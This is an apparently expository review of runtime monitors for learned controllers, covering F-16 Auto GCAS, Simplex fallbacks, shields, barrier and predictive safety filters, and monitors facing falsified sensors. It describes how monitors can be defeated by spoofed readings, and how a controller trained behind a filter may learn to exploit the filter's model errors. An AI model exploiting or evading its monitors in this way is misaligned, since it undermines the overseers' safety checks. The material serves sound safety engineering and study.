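The best evidence from service comes from a system whose unverified controller is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or have passed out in a tight turn. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Since late 2014 it has fitted F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path, with a buffer, touches the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level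 and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system had saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by about 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and counting a save requires someone to judge that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Twelve saves in under five years is between two and three a year, about the rate at which the Air Force used to lose F-16s this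 way. This is roughly the number expected if the system prevented most of these crashes, although the size of the fleet and the hours it flew may have changed. The system remains in use, and a photograph from Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026.

A 2009 NASA briefing, which drew on 22 years of development and more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight, listed the designers' priorities for Auto GCAS as "do no harm" first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Preventing collisions ranked third because pilots can switch the system off, so a monitor that intervened even slightly too readily could end up protecting nobody. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

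In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would accept by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could still avoid the ground. The Air Force team set the system to act even later, with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most pilots would not object to an intervention that late, but it leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the predicted path.

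The first two priorities also create gaps in the protection. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that Auto GCAS not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The last exception exists because a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. In all these cases, as when the system is switched off, no monitor can override the pilot's commands. The designers accepted these gaps so that pilots would leave the system on the rest of the time.

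Light aircraft have proved harder. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a NASA version for small aeroplanes in more than 60,000 simulated conditions and found that it protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of them. When they ran it on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30 per cent, especially around airports, where pilots fly low on purpose. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, reported few nuisance interventions with software from the same NASA programme, but from only 53 flights and about 61 hours in the air. The recorded tracks cover far more ordinary flying but are less precise than an aircraft's own instruments, and Hook and colleagues traced at least one false activation to an error in recorded altitude.

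### What caution costs

One objection to Simplex is that a cautious monitor wastes the skill that made engineers want a learned controller. Bansal and colleagues measured this loss in a driving simulator, where they made a learned driver fail to detect a stationary obstacle. They tested an older monitor, which can only stop the car, and a newer one, which also uses the learned lane detection. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it just outside.

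| | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Newer monitor | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The older monitor prevented ten crashes and disrupted nine trips past a harmless obstacle. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a car meets each situation, which the experiment was not designed to measure. The simulation also ended each run when the car came to a full stop, whereas a real car could have set off again. Routes with the newer monitor still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the car is also more likely to crash with the newer monitor than with the older one, though no more likely than without a monitor.

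Another way to recover some performance is to let the learned controller revise a rejected command. The safety layer reports which constraint the command broke, and the fallback takes over only if the revised command also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a different simulator, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. Their proof still holds with the retry because they assume the check never passes an unsafe command. Wan and colleagues calculated that with a statistical check, each retry would raise the risk.

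How much power the battery loses to the fallback depends heavily on the controller. If the controller always commands full power, the cycle of 25 minutes on and 20 minutes off gives an average P of about 0.56. The blunt rule P ≤ 0.81 would deliver more, because heating grows with the square of the power, so delivering the same energy in bursts heats the transformer more. A controller that had learned where the threshold lies could run at full power for an hour, then drop to 0.79 and never trigger the fallback. Compared with the blunt rule, it would deliver more power for the first hour and 0.02 less after that.

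The designers could also choose a less drastic fallback that holds P at 0.8. At that power the transformer settles at 106.8 °C, so it would stay within the limit from any safe starting temperature, and the battery would keep earning money. In air at 40 °C, though, the transformer would settle at 116.8 °C under this fallback, whereas idling the battery lets the transformer cool in any weather.

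## Masking and correcting a learned controller's commands

A fallback controller replaces the learned controller entirely, even if the rejected command was only slightly too strong. If the battery's controller proposes P = 0.9 when anything up to 0.87 would be safe, a fallback that idles the battery gives up 0.87 of useful power to avoid an excess of 0.03. The monitor can waste less power by changing only that command and keeping the learned controller running.

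Much of the work on this concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 works that guarantee safety during the trials as well as afterwards, and sorted them by how they intervene:

- *Action masking* removes unsafe actions from the controller's options before it chooses.
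- *Action replacement* lets the controller choose freely, then substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute may have nothing to do with the original.
- *Action projection* substitutes the safe action nearest to the one the controller chose. A monitor that works this way is a *safety filter*.

Every such design needs a test that passes an action only if it is certain to keep the system safe and leave at least one passing action at the next step. By the same induction as for the recoverable set, a system that starts with a passing action will always have one. The test may reject some safe actions.

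Suppose the transformer is at 100 °C, the highest safe power is 0.87, and the controller picks from three levels. It gives P = 0.4 a probability of 0.2, P = 0.8 a probability of 0.3 and full power a probability of 0.5. A mask sets the probability of full power to zero and scales up the other two in proportion, to 0.4 and 0.6. Replacement leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if the controller picks full power, the monitor sends a random safe level or the fallback's P = 0 instead. Replacement with the fallback's command is Simplex with control returned at every step. A safety filter reduces full power to 0.87, if the inverter accepts any value.

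Masking is harder when the controller can output any number, because there is no list of commands to delete from. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the controller's output range to fit the safe range, so that every output corresponds to a safe command. Their method requires the two ranges to have the same midpoint. For the battery at 100 °C, the range would be 0.13 to 0.87, and the controller could no longer idle the battery.

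### Shields built from temporal logic

If a system has a manageable number of states, designers can work out the safe actions in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a monitor they call a *shield* from a safety rule and a simplified, finite model of the system. They write the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on", so G(level < 100) requires a level to stay below 100 forever. X means "at the next step".

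The worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

The algorithm treats this as a game. At each turn the environment picks what the water does, within the limits of the model, and the controller picks the valve setting. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which each available setting could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The controller can always win from the unmarked states. The shield permits a setting only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the environment does.

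Working backwards from an overflow shows which commands the shield must forbid. If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100 and the tank could overflow. The same is true at 96 litres with two seconds left, because the level could reach 98 a second later. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 96 in one second, so the shield forbids it. At 93 litres, the level could reach at most 99 before the valve may close, so the shield allows opening it. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could drain the tank in the three seconds before it may reopen.

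The full game for this small tank has 602 states. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small models. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield is as permissive as the model allows, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation of the rule, whatever the controller did next.

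A shield can mask unsafe actions before the controller chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method for replacing actions, the controller submits a ranked list and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action. In their simulations, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed when it had a shield, and it learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In a submarine video game, a shield that enforced rules about when to surface did not change the learner's performance.

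### Control barrier functions

A transformer's temperature varies continuously, so a finite model would have to chop it into steps. Control engineers more often describe the protected set with a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. It is a *control barrier function* if some available command can always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (More general versions replace αh with other increasing functions of h.) The condition limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. On the boundary, where h is 0, it may not fall at all. A system that obeys the condition from a safe start keeps h at or above h(0) · e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

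At each moment the filter finds, among the commands that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the proposed command. If the system's rate of change depends linearly on the command and closeness means ordinary distance, this small optimisation problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve efficiently.

For the battery, let h = 110 − T, the number of degrees left before the limit, and let α = 1/30 per minute. The transformer warms at (30 + 120P² − T)/60 °C a minute, and h falls at the same rate. The condition becomes

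(30 + 120P² − T)/60 ≤ (110 − T)/30,

which simplifies to

P² ≤ (190 − T)/120.

The filter therefore allows full power at or below 70 °C, up to 0.87 at 100 °C, and up to 0.82 at 110 °C (0.816 before rounding, which a real filter would round down). Heating depends on P², so the condition is linear if the filter treats P² as the command. Because power is the only number to adjust, the optimisation only has to cap the proposed power at the limit.

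When there are several commands, the correction may have to adjust them together. Suppose two smaller batteries share the transformer and their combined power may not exceed 0.87. If the controller proposes 0.50 and 0.45, the total is 0.08 too high. The nearest safe pair is 0.46 and 0.41, which reduces each command by 0.04.

If the controller always proposes full power, the filtered battery runs at full power for 24 minutes from a cold start. The filter then gradually lowers the power towards 0.816 while the transformer approaches 110 °C without crossing it. The latched Simplex design averaged about 0.56 with the same controller.

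The designers set how early the filter acts by choosing α. With α = 1/60, the condition reduces to P ≤ 0.816 at every temperature, almost exactly the battery's original blunt rule. With α = 1/10, the filter allows full power up to 102 °C and then cuts it more steeply.

These limits follow from the continuous-time rule, which assumes that the filter recalculates at every instant. A real filter, like the switching monitor, checks only at intervals, so the designers must add a margin. With checks every five minutes and α = 1/30, the margin is small. To slow the approach as much as the continuous rule does, the filter must lower its limit at 100 °C from 0.866 to 0.862. With α = 1 per minute, the continuous rule allows full power up to 109.3 °C. If the filter held that command for five minutes, the transformer would reach 112.6 °C.

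Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a braking rule with this kind of margin built in. A vehicle moving at speed v may choose acceleration a for the next t seconds only if its distance to an obstacle exceeds

[v² + (a + B)(at² + 2tv)] / 2B,

where B is its strongest braking. They add a further allowance for errors in the perceived positions. The formula is the distance the vehicle covers before the next check plus the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 metres per second with B = 5, stopping at once takes 10 metres. A vehicle that first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second needs 17.35.

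Finding h is usually the hard part. The temperature margin works for the battery because every safe temperature is recoverable. For a vehicle, h must account for speed as well as distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding h is even harder when obstacles move, and that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* plans ahead, so it doesn't need such a function over the whole safe set. At each check, it searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the predicted states safe for a fixed number of steps and ends in a *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Of these sequences, it picks one whose first command is closest to the proposed command, and executes that first command. If it finds no such sequence, it continues with the previous plan, much as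 Black-Box Simplex does.

For the battery, the terminal set can be every transformer temperature up to 110 °C, with idling as the known controller. The filter then only has to check, every five minutes, that the transformer will still be within its limit five minutes later. It allows full power up to 106.5 °C, the threshold of the earlier switching rule, but above that it reduces the power instead of cutting it to zero.

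| Transformer temperature | Highest power, barrier filter (α = 1/30, continuous) | Highest power, predictive filter (five-minute checks) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 °C | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 °C | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 108 °C | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 110 °C | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The predictive filter allows more commands because it checks where each command leads instead of limiting the speed of approach. It also requires more computation at each step. Krasowski and colleagues report that for fast systems, versions that account for disturbances are often practical only if the system is linear. Moving obstacles are a problem here too, because a place that is safe to stop now may not be safe later.

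### Comparing the interventions

Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same set of verified states for all three methods, with five learning algorithms and ten random starts for each. None of the protected controllers broke a safety limit, while the unprotected ones did during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

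On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and required intervention much less often than projection. Masking did well on the pendulum when the controller could output any number, but had mixed results on the quadrotor, where the shrunken range matched the safe commands less closely.

Projection performed surprisingly weakly, given that it changes each command the least. Krasowski and colleagues found that it tends to leave the system close to the edge of the verified set, where few safe commands remain at the next step. Small rounding errors can then leave the optimiser with no solution. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive filter for the system.

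That advice is based on two small simulated tasks, and the best substitute may differ between applications. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a fail-safe substitute worked better than a random one. Once operators have finished training the equipment, the learning results matter less, and projection is still attractive for the same reason as before. A random substitute for the battery at 100 °C would average 0.43, half of what the filter delivers.

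### LabGuard and its intervention rates

A filter may rarely intervene because the controller is good or because the filter misses unsafe commands. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a recent system for laboratory robots, shows how hard it can be to tell which. It uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into a structured format, and a compiler turns each translation into a fixed monitor. While the robot works, the monitors check each proposed action against the contents and temperature of each container, and the system passes, modifies or blocks it. No language model runs inside the control loop.

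In simulation, the system intervened on 0.07 to 0.42 per cent of control steps, depending on the task. The controller had learned each task from about 50 demonstrations. Success rates did not fall on any of the 14 tasks. On one that involved heating a liquid, success rose from 33 to 47 per cent, although results for that task varied by about ten percentage points between random starts.

The system also recorded 0.2 to 0.6 safety violations per episode on these tasks. Its own safety layer counted them, so violations involving a hazard that none of the monitors covers would not be included.

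Yang and colleagues then set up a pouring task to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak controller. Interventions rose to 3.2 per cent of steps. Success rose from 10 to 40 per cent, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The main text calls the scoring for this test independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, the scorer replayed each run through the safety layer's own compiled monitors. It could count violations by the unprotected controller, but would miss any that those monitors could not detect. Collisions, which the researchers counted separately, fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per episode.

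In a test on 70 scripted unsafe scenarios, monitors compiled from perfect, human-checked translations caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards the format could not express, such as some reactions that give off heat. Monitors compiled from the trained language model's translations caught 41 of the 70.

LabGuard's filter for the robot's movements is modelled on a barrier function, with margins around each joint's limits. It does not solve an optimisation problem, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that it provides a barrier function's guarantee.

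### What a controller learns behind a filter

A controller trained behind a safety filter may never learn to be safe by itself. Suppose the filter caps the battery controller's commands at 0.87 when the transformer is at 100 °C. Commands of 1 and 0.87 then produce the same power and earn the same money, so training gives the controller no incentive to prefer 0.87. If a technician later disconnects the filter, a controller that has settled on full power will heat the transformer from 100 °C to its limit in 13 minutes.

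Alshiekh and colleagues accept that unsafe proposals can become part of the learner's best strategy if it credits its rejected action with the reward that the substitute earned. They also considered penalizing the learner for each unsafe proposal, but found no guarantee that this would remove every one. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training. The effect can be strong. Networks that Phan and colleagues trained on silently corrected commands failed in every test without a monitor.

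One reply is that the filter is a permanent part of the system, so only the combined behaviour matters. In support of this, Hunt and colleagues proved that if a learning algorithm would find the most rewarding behaviour without a monitor, it finds the most rewarding safe behaviour when a monitor replaces unsafe commands with random safe ones. In four simulated environments, including some where breaking the safety rule would have earned more reward, their system earned competitive rewards without entering an unsafe state.

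Random replacement probably also discourages unsafe proposals. A controller that proposes an unsafe action gets a random safe action, which is usually worse than the best safe action it could have picked itself. Projection doesn't discourage unsafe proposals in this way, because the nearest safe action is often the one the controller would pick anyway. This may help explain why projection intervened more often in the comparison by Krasowski and colleagues.

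Designers can add the missing incentive by penalizing the learner for each intervention. In that comparison, a constant penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the learners with penalties settled on an unnecessarily long route, and only a learner that submitted ranked lists and received no penalties found the best one.

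A penalty is therefore worth trying, but it cannot justify removing the filter. The reply about combined behaviour holds only if every command goes through the filter. On a path that bypasses it, a controller that relies on the filter is more dangerous than one that has learned the limits.

### When the model is wrong

Every method described here uses a model to decide which commands are safe, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. In the shield's game, the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds after that point. If the tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres a second instead of 2, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

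The battery's barrier filter assumes air at 30 °C. In 40 °C air, a controller that always proposes full power would bring the transformer to 115 °C, which exceeds the 110 °C limit that the filter provably enforces in the model. Under the blunt rule, the transformer would reach 119 °C. The filter keeps it cooler because above 110 °C the barrier condition requires h to rise again, so the filter keeps reducing the power.

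Defenders reply that an inaccurate model is enough if it includes everything the real system might do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model *conformant*. It can be much simpler than the system, with a bounded disturbance to cover what it leaves out, and engineers can test it against recordings of the real equipment. If the battery's designers allow for air temperatures up to 40 °C, the condition becomes P² ≤ (180 − T)/120, and the transformer stays within its limit in the heatwave. In ordinary weather the transformer then settles at 105 °C with the battery at 0.79, so the protection reduces the battery's output by about 0.03 of full power all year round.

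This reply is sound where engineers know the physics and can bound the disturbances, but weaker when the model is learned from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Optimisation makes this worse because it can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A controller that trains behind a filter with such a model could learn to exploit the model's errors, because the commands that the filter wrongly passes may earn the highest reward.

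Designers can also check the model while the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which a second monitor compares the system's recent behaviour with the model's predictions. A later version starts with several candidate models, and its guarantee holds if at least one of them is correct throughout. In the heatwave, the battery's transformer would warm 0.17 °C a minute faster than the formula predicts. If the temperature reading stayed at 100 °C for half an hour when the model predicted a 4 °C drop, that would be good reason for the monitor to reject the model.

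## What the monitor must know

Every monitor for the battery except the blunt rule P ≤ 0.81 depends on the transformer's temperature, which it gets over the sensor line. If the sensor reads low, the transformer can overheat even though the monitor checks every command and follows its rule correctly. Suppose the reading is 5 °C low. The switching monitor, which checks every five minutes and hands control to the fallback above 106.5 °C, then accepts full power until the transformer's true temperature is 111.5 °C, which is over its 110 °C limit. If a check falls exactly at that point, the transformer reaches 114.6 °C before the next check.

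Designers can allow for an error if they know its limit. If the sensor is never more than 5 °C out, they can lower the threshold to 101.5 °C and accept the lost power. No margin is large enough for a sensor that sticks at 60 °C, or for an attacker who can send any reading. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to falsify a drone's readings, including fake GPS signals, sounds that disturb its motion sensors, and compromised hardware drivers. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers falsified a car's speed measurements. The anti-lock brakes respond to those measurements, so with false ones this safety device could make the driver lose control of the car.

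### When the controller and the monitor share a sensor

A false reading does more harm if the learned controller relies on it too. A well-trained battery controller would normally reduce power as the transformer neared its limit, so the monitor would rarely have to act. If both use the same thermometer and it reads 5 °C low, the controller keeps the power up and the monitor allows it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single fault defeats two protections that should back each other up.

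Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 100, and the monitor fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, they coincide in one hour out of 100,000. If half of the monitor's failures come from a sensor fault that also causes the controller's dangerous error, they coincide in about one hour out of 2,000, which is 50 times as often.

A second copy of the monitor would not help, because it would receive the same false reading. Bansal and colleagues note that duplicated computers remain vulnerable to correlated faults and to faults in their common design, and that different algorithms or different kinds of sensor share fewer weaknesses. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), drawing the controller, monitor and fallback separately on a diagram does not make them independent, and the safety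 case also has to examine shared power, processors, memory, timing and communication. Wang and colleagues add that when a learned model checks a learned controller, both can make the same errors if they were trained on the same data.

Shared errors also limit what engineers gain by adding more checks. Suppose a command must pass three checks, and each wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe commands. If their errors were independent, about one unsafe command in 8,000 would pass all three. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which concerns checks on language models' answers, does not assume independence and lets the false-admission rate vary from case to case. If all the checks, including any that engineers add, miss the same 4 per cent of unsafe commands, at least 4 per cent will get through.

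### How many false sensors a monitor can withstand

One remedy is to install more sensors. Suppose the transformer has three thermometers, and at most one gives false readings while the others are accurate. If two read 112 °C and the third reads 100 °C, at least one of the two that agree must be accurate, so the transformer is at 112 °C. With only two thermometers, one reading 112 °C and the other 100 °C, there is no way to tell which is false. In general, tolerating q false thermometers requires at least 2q + 1 thermometers in total.

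Most systems measure different quantities in different places, so counting sensors is not enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a general condition for Simplex monitors. It is about mobile phone networks, where a learned controller may shift load between cells, the areas that individual base stations serve. The monitor relies partly on reports from handsets, and an attacker can easily obtain a handset.

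A channel is a single stream of measurements. If the measurements contain no noise, a monitor can withstand q falsified channels if and only if any 2q channels can be removed and the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity. "Withstand" here means keeping the system in its safe set without interrupting the learned controller while the system is well inside that set. The monitor does not need to measure the quantity directly if it can calculate it from readings over time and a model. For example, it can calculate a vehicle's speed from a series of position readings.

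The number is 2q because an attacker has to falsify only half of the readings that distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one. Take a transformer with two thermometers, A and B, one of which may be false, and compare two possible histories:

| | Transformer at start | Transformer after five minutes at full power | Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is false | 109 °C | 112.3 °C | 99, then 103.1 | 109, then 112.3 |
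| B is false | 99 °C | 103.1 °C | 99, then 103.1 | 109, then 112.3 |

The readings are identical in both histories. In each, the true and false temperatures both follow the temperature formula, so comparing the readings with the model does not reveal which thermometer is false. Any monitor that receives only these readings must treat the two histories alike. If it lets the controller run when B is false, it also lets the transformer overheat when A is false. If it switches to the fallback, it needlessly interrupts a transformer at 99 °C when B is false. Neither more computing power nor a detector trained on more examples of attacks would let the monitor distinguish the two histories.

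Al-Eryani's proof builds such a pair of histories for any linear system that fails the condition. In such a system, some change in state shows up on at most 2q channels, now or later. The attacker cancels it on q of them, and what the monitor receives on the others is consistent with an attack on those channels. This half of the theorem also holds with noisy measurements, but it requires that the learned controller can produce the hidden change. The controller couldn't do so in simulated networks with six cells but only one or two actuators.

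The main simulation has six cells in a ring, six channels derived from handset reports and two counters inside base stations. One change in the load shows up on only four of these eight channels, so an attacker who controls two of the four can hide it. Al-Eryani ran this attack against several monitors, which differ in how they handle the states that fit the readings:

| Monitor's rule | Largest load deviation (overload at 1) | Switch to fallback |
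|---|---|---|
| Accept one plausible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Fit a single estimate to all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switch whenever the plausible states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switch when any plausible state is too close to overload | 0.58 | Step 13 |

The second rule, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, survived the attack, so the simulation does not show that existing monitors fail. This result does not contradict the theorem either, because a monitor that switches in response to these readings would also switch if the network were safe and the readings came from an attack on the other two channels. Old information can be as harmful as false information. When Al-Eryani removed the step that updates the last rule's estimate, the rule failed, and the monitor switched two steps after the network had left the safe set.

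The theorem builds on earlier results. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi had already proved the 2q condition for recovering a system's full state. In 2024, Tan and colleagues proved that a version based only on the safety-relevant quantity is enough for a safety filter on a linear system, given some further conditions. Al-Eryani adds a proof that this version is necessary for a switching monitor. The theorem assumes an instant response and an attacker who keeps to the same channels. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who rotates between channels can defeat some arrangements that otherwise hold. Al-Eryani's paper and the 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues are both preprints, and neither appears to have received a published reply yet.

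### Trusted sensors and true readings

The 2q condition allows for an attacker on any channel, but engineers often know that some channels are out of reach. Someone who controls handsets, for example, can't rewrite a counter inside a base station. When Al-Eryani added a third such counter to the simulated network, the network could withstand two false channels if any channel might be false, and all six handset channels being false if only those might be. The three counters determine the load by themselves, so the monitor can ignore the handsets.

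With only two counters, the network could withstand one false channel. Trusting the counters did not raise that number, because two counters do not determine the load. For the battery, one accurate thermometer would be enough, even if all the others were false, as long as it was wired directly to the monitor and no attacker could reach it.

Engineers can also make the system withstand more false channels with the same sensors by narrowing the safety condition. The simulated network with two counters can withstand one false channel if the monitor must protect every cell, two if it must protect one particular cell, and three if only the total load matters. But the narrower condition gives a weaker guarantee, since a limit on the total does not stop a single cell from overloading. The gain also depends on the network's layout. Across 32 simulated networks, limiting only the total load raised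 the number of false channels the network could withstand in 78 per cent of cases, but never where the cells formed a chain.

A digital signature shows that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but it does not make the sensor trustworthy. If a thermometer comes loose from a transformer, or someone points a fan at it, it still measures its own temperature correctly and signs the result, but the reading is wrong for the transformer. *Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) finds a similar gap in the security standards for open mobile networks, which concentrate on identity, access and encryption and implicitly assume that a component that has proved its identity will keep behaving properly.

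Sometimes an attacker changes what is being measured, and the reading stays accurate. For example, someone might overload a cell with real traffic from their own phones, which then report the overload accurately. The monitor can respond correctly because its data match the real state. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the fallback kept the network safe against two extra sessions per period but not against five. It failed for lack of capacity, so better sensors would not have helped.

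Agreement between sources doesn't prove that they are right either. One proposal for supervising learned agents in phone networks gives each agent a trust score based on how well its reports match what the others expect. Al-Eryani built a version with five agents. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker falsified the measurements that the agents received, each agent reasoned correctly from the false data it was given. No score fell below 0.48, even though the network left the safe set.

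### Acting on every plausible state

If the readings leave several states possible, the monitor can allow only commands that are safe in all of them. With thermometer A at 99 °C and B at 109 °C, it would act as if the transformer were at 109 °C and switch to the fallback. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor never misses an unsafe state, however poor its sensors are, as long as the states it treats as possible include the true one.

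Better sensors then give the learned controller more time in control. An attacker who controls one of two thermometers can make it read 120 °C all day and keep the battery idle, which costs the owner money but does not damage the transformer. If a system's fallback is itself risky or expensive, an attacker who can trigger it at will may be almost as serious a threat as one who can disable the monitor.

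Ordinary noise also reduces the controller's time, by an amount that designers can calculate. Suppose the three thermometers may each be 1 °C out even when they are honest, and one may be false. Every plausible temperature must be within 1 °C of at least two readings, and at least one of those readings is honest. A transformer at 104.5 °C could therefore look as hot as 106.5 °C, so the monitor can promise not to interrupt the controller only up to 104.5 °C. Al-Eryani's general condition for avoiding unnecessary switches is

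γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀),

where v is the limit on the noise, τ is the level at which the monitor switches, and τ₀ is the level up to which the controller should run undisturbed. The factor γ measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity shows up on the channels that remain after the loss of the worst 2q. For the thermometers, v and γ are both 1, so τ must be at least 2 °C above τ₀.

This formula shows how the simpler test, which checks only whether the remaining channels determine the quantity at all, can mislead. Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated measurements with an error of about 0.14 per cent. The fitted model implied that the network could withstand three false channels, when the true number was one, because small errors in the model made some invisible changes appear very faintly visible. Any real noise would hide such traces, so a claim about how many false channels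 a network can withstand means little unless it also gives the smallest value of γ accepted.

Safety filters can use the same approach. In their drone study, Tan and colleagues gave the filter two position sensors and two speed sensors for each direction. If an attacker shifts one position sensor's readings by a constant amount, the drone has two plausible positions, and the speed readings cannot show which is right. The filter considers only commands that satisfy a barrier condition, with a margin for noise, at every plausible position, and picks the one closest to the proposed command. In flight tests with a falsified sensor, the drone behaved unsafely without this filter and stayed safe with it. The proof assumes that a suitable command always exists, which is hard to verify in general. When the filter found none, it told the drone to stop moving.

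Tan and colleagues assume a limit on how many sensors can give false readings, but not on how false those readings can be. *GUARDIAN* (2026) instead assumes a limit on the strength of the attack. It covers neural networks that estimate a system's state from inputs such as camera images. It uses verification tools for neural networks to calculate every state that could lie behind a slightly altered input, and filters commands against all of them. This suits small alterations designed to fool a network, but would not cover an attacker who replaces the whole image.

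### Errors with known rates

Many monitors face no attacker and make random errors. Engineers can measure how often these errors happen, so the guarantee becomes a probability. Al-Eryani cites a design by Kaczmarek that uses measured rates of missed dangers and false alarms, along with the distribution of detection delays, to limit the risk of failure over a given period. An attacker's false readings have no such rate, because the attacker chooses when and how to send them.

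Engineers can measure the rates by running the monitor on cases whose correct answers they know. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks of software agents' work, requires reporting both the share of defective items that a check passes and the share of good ones that it rejects. A check that rejects everything would look perfect if only the first number were reported.

Knowing the false-admission rate is not enough to judge the risk if the controller can retry. Wan and colleagues calculated that a 5 per cent rate gives a 0.40 probability of at least one false admission after ten tries and 0.92 after fifty. These figures assume independent errors, because each proposal in their example has its own noisy measurement. If all the proposals depend on the same measurement error and pass or fail together, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, the errors never overlap and the probabilities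 add up, reaching 0.50 after ten tries and certainty after twenty. So correlated errors, which weaken a series of checks on one command, can make a single check safer against repeated commands.

Designers rarely know how the errors are correlated, but if the monitor certifies the whole set of admissible commands in advance, as Wan and colleagues propose, they do not need to. When its readings are uncertain, the monitor computes a range of plausible states and keeps only the commands that are safe throughout that range. Suppose the transformer could be anywhere between 98 and 102 °C. The barrier filter from the previous section would allow power P up to 0.87 at the lower temperature but only 0.85 at the higher one (rounding down), so the monitor certifies every P from 0 to 0.85. These commands are safe as long as the true temperature is in the range.

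The probability of breaking the safety requirement during a run is then at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

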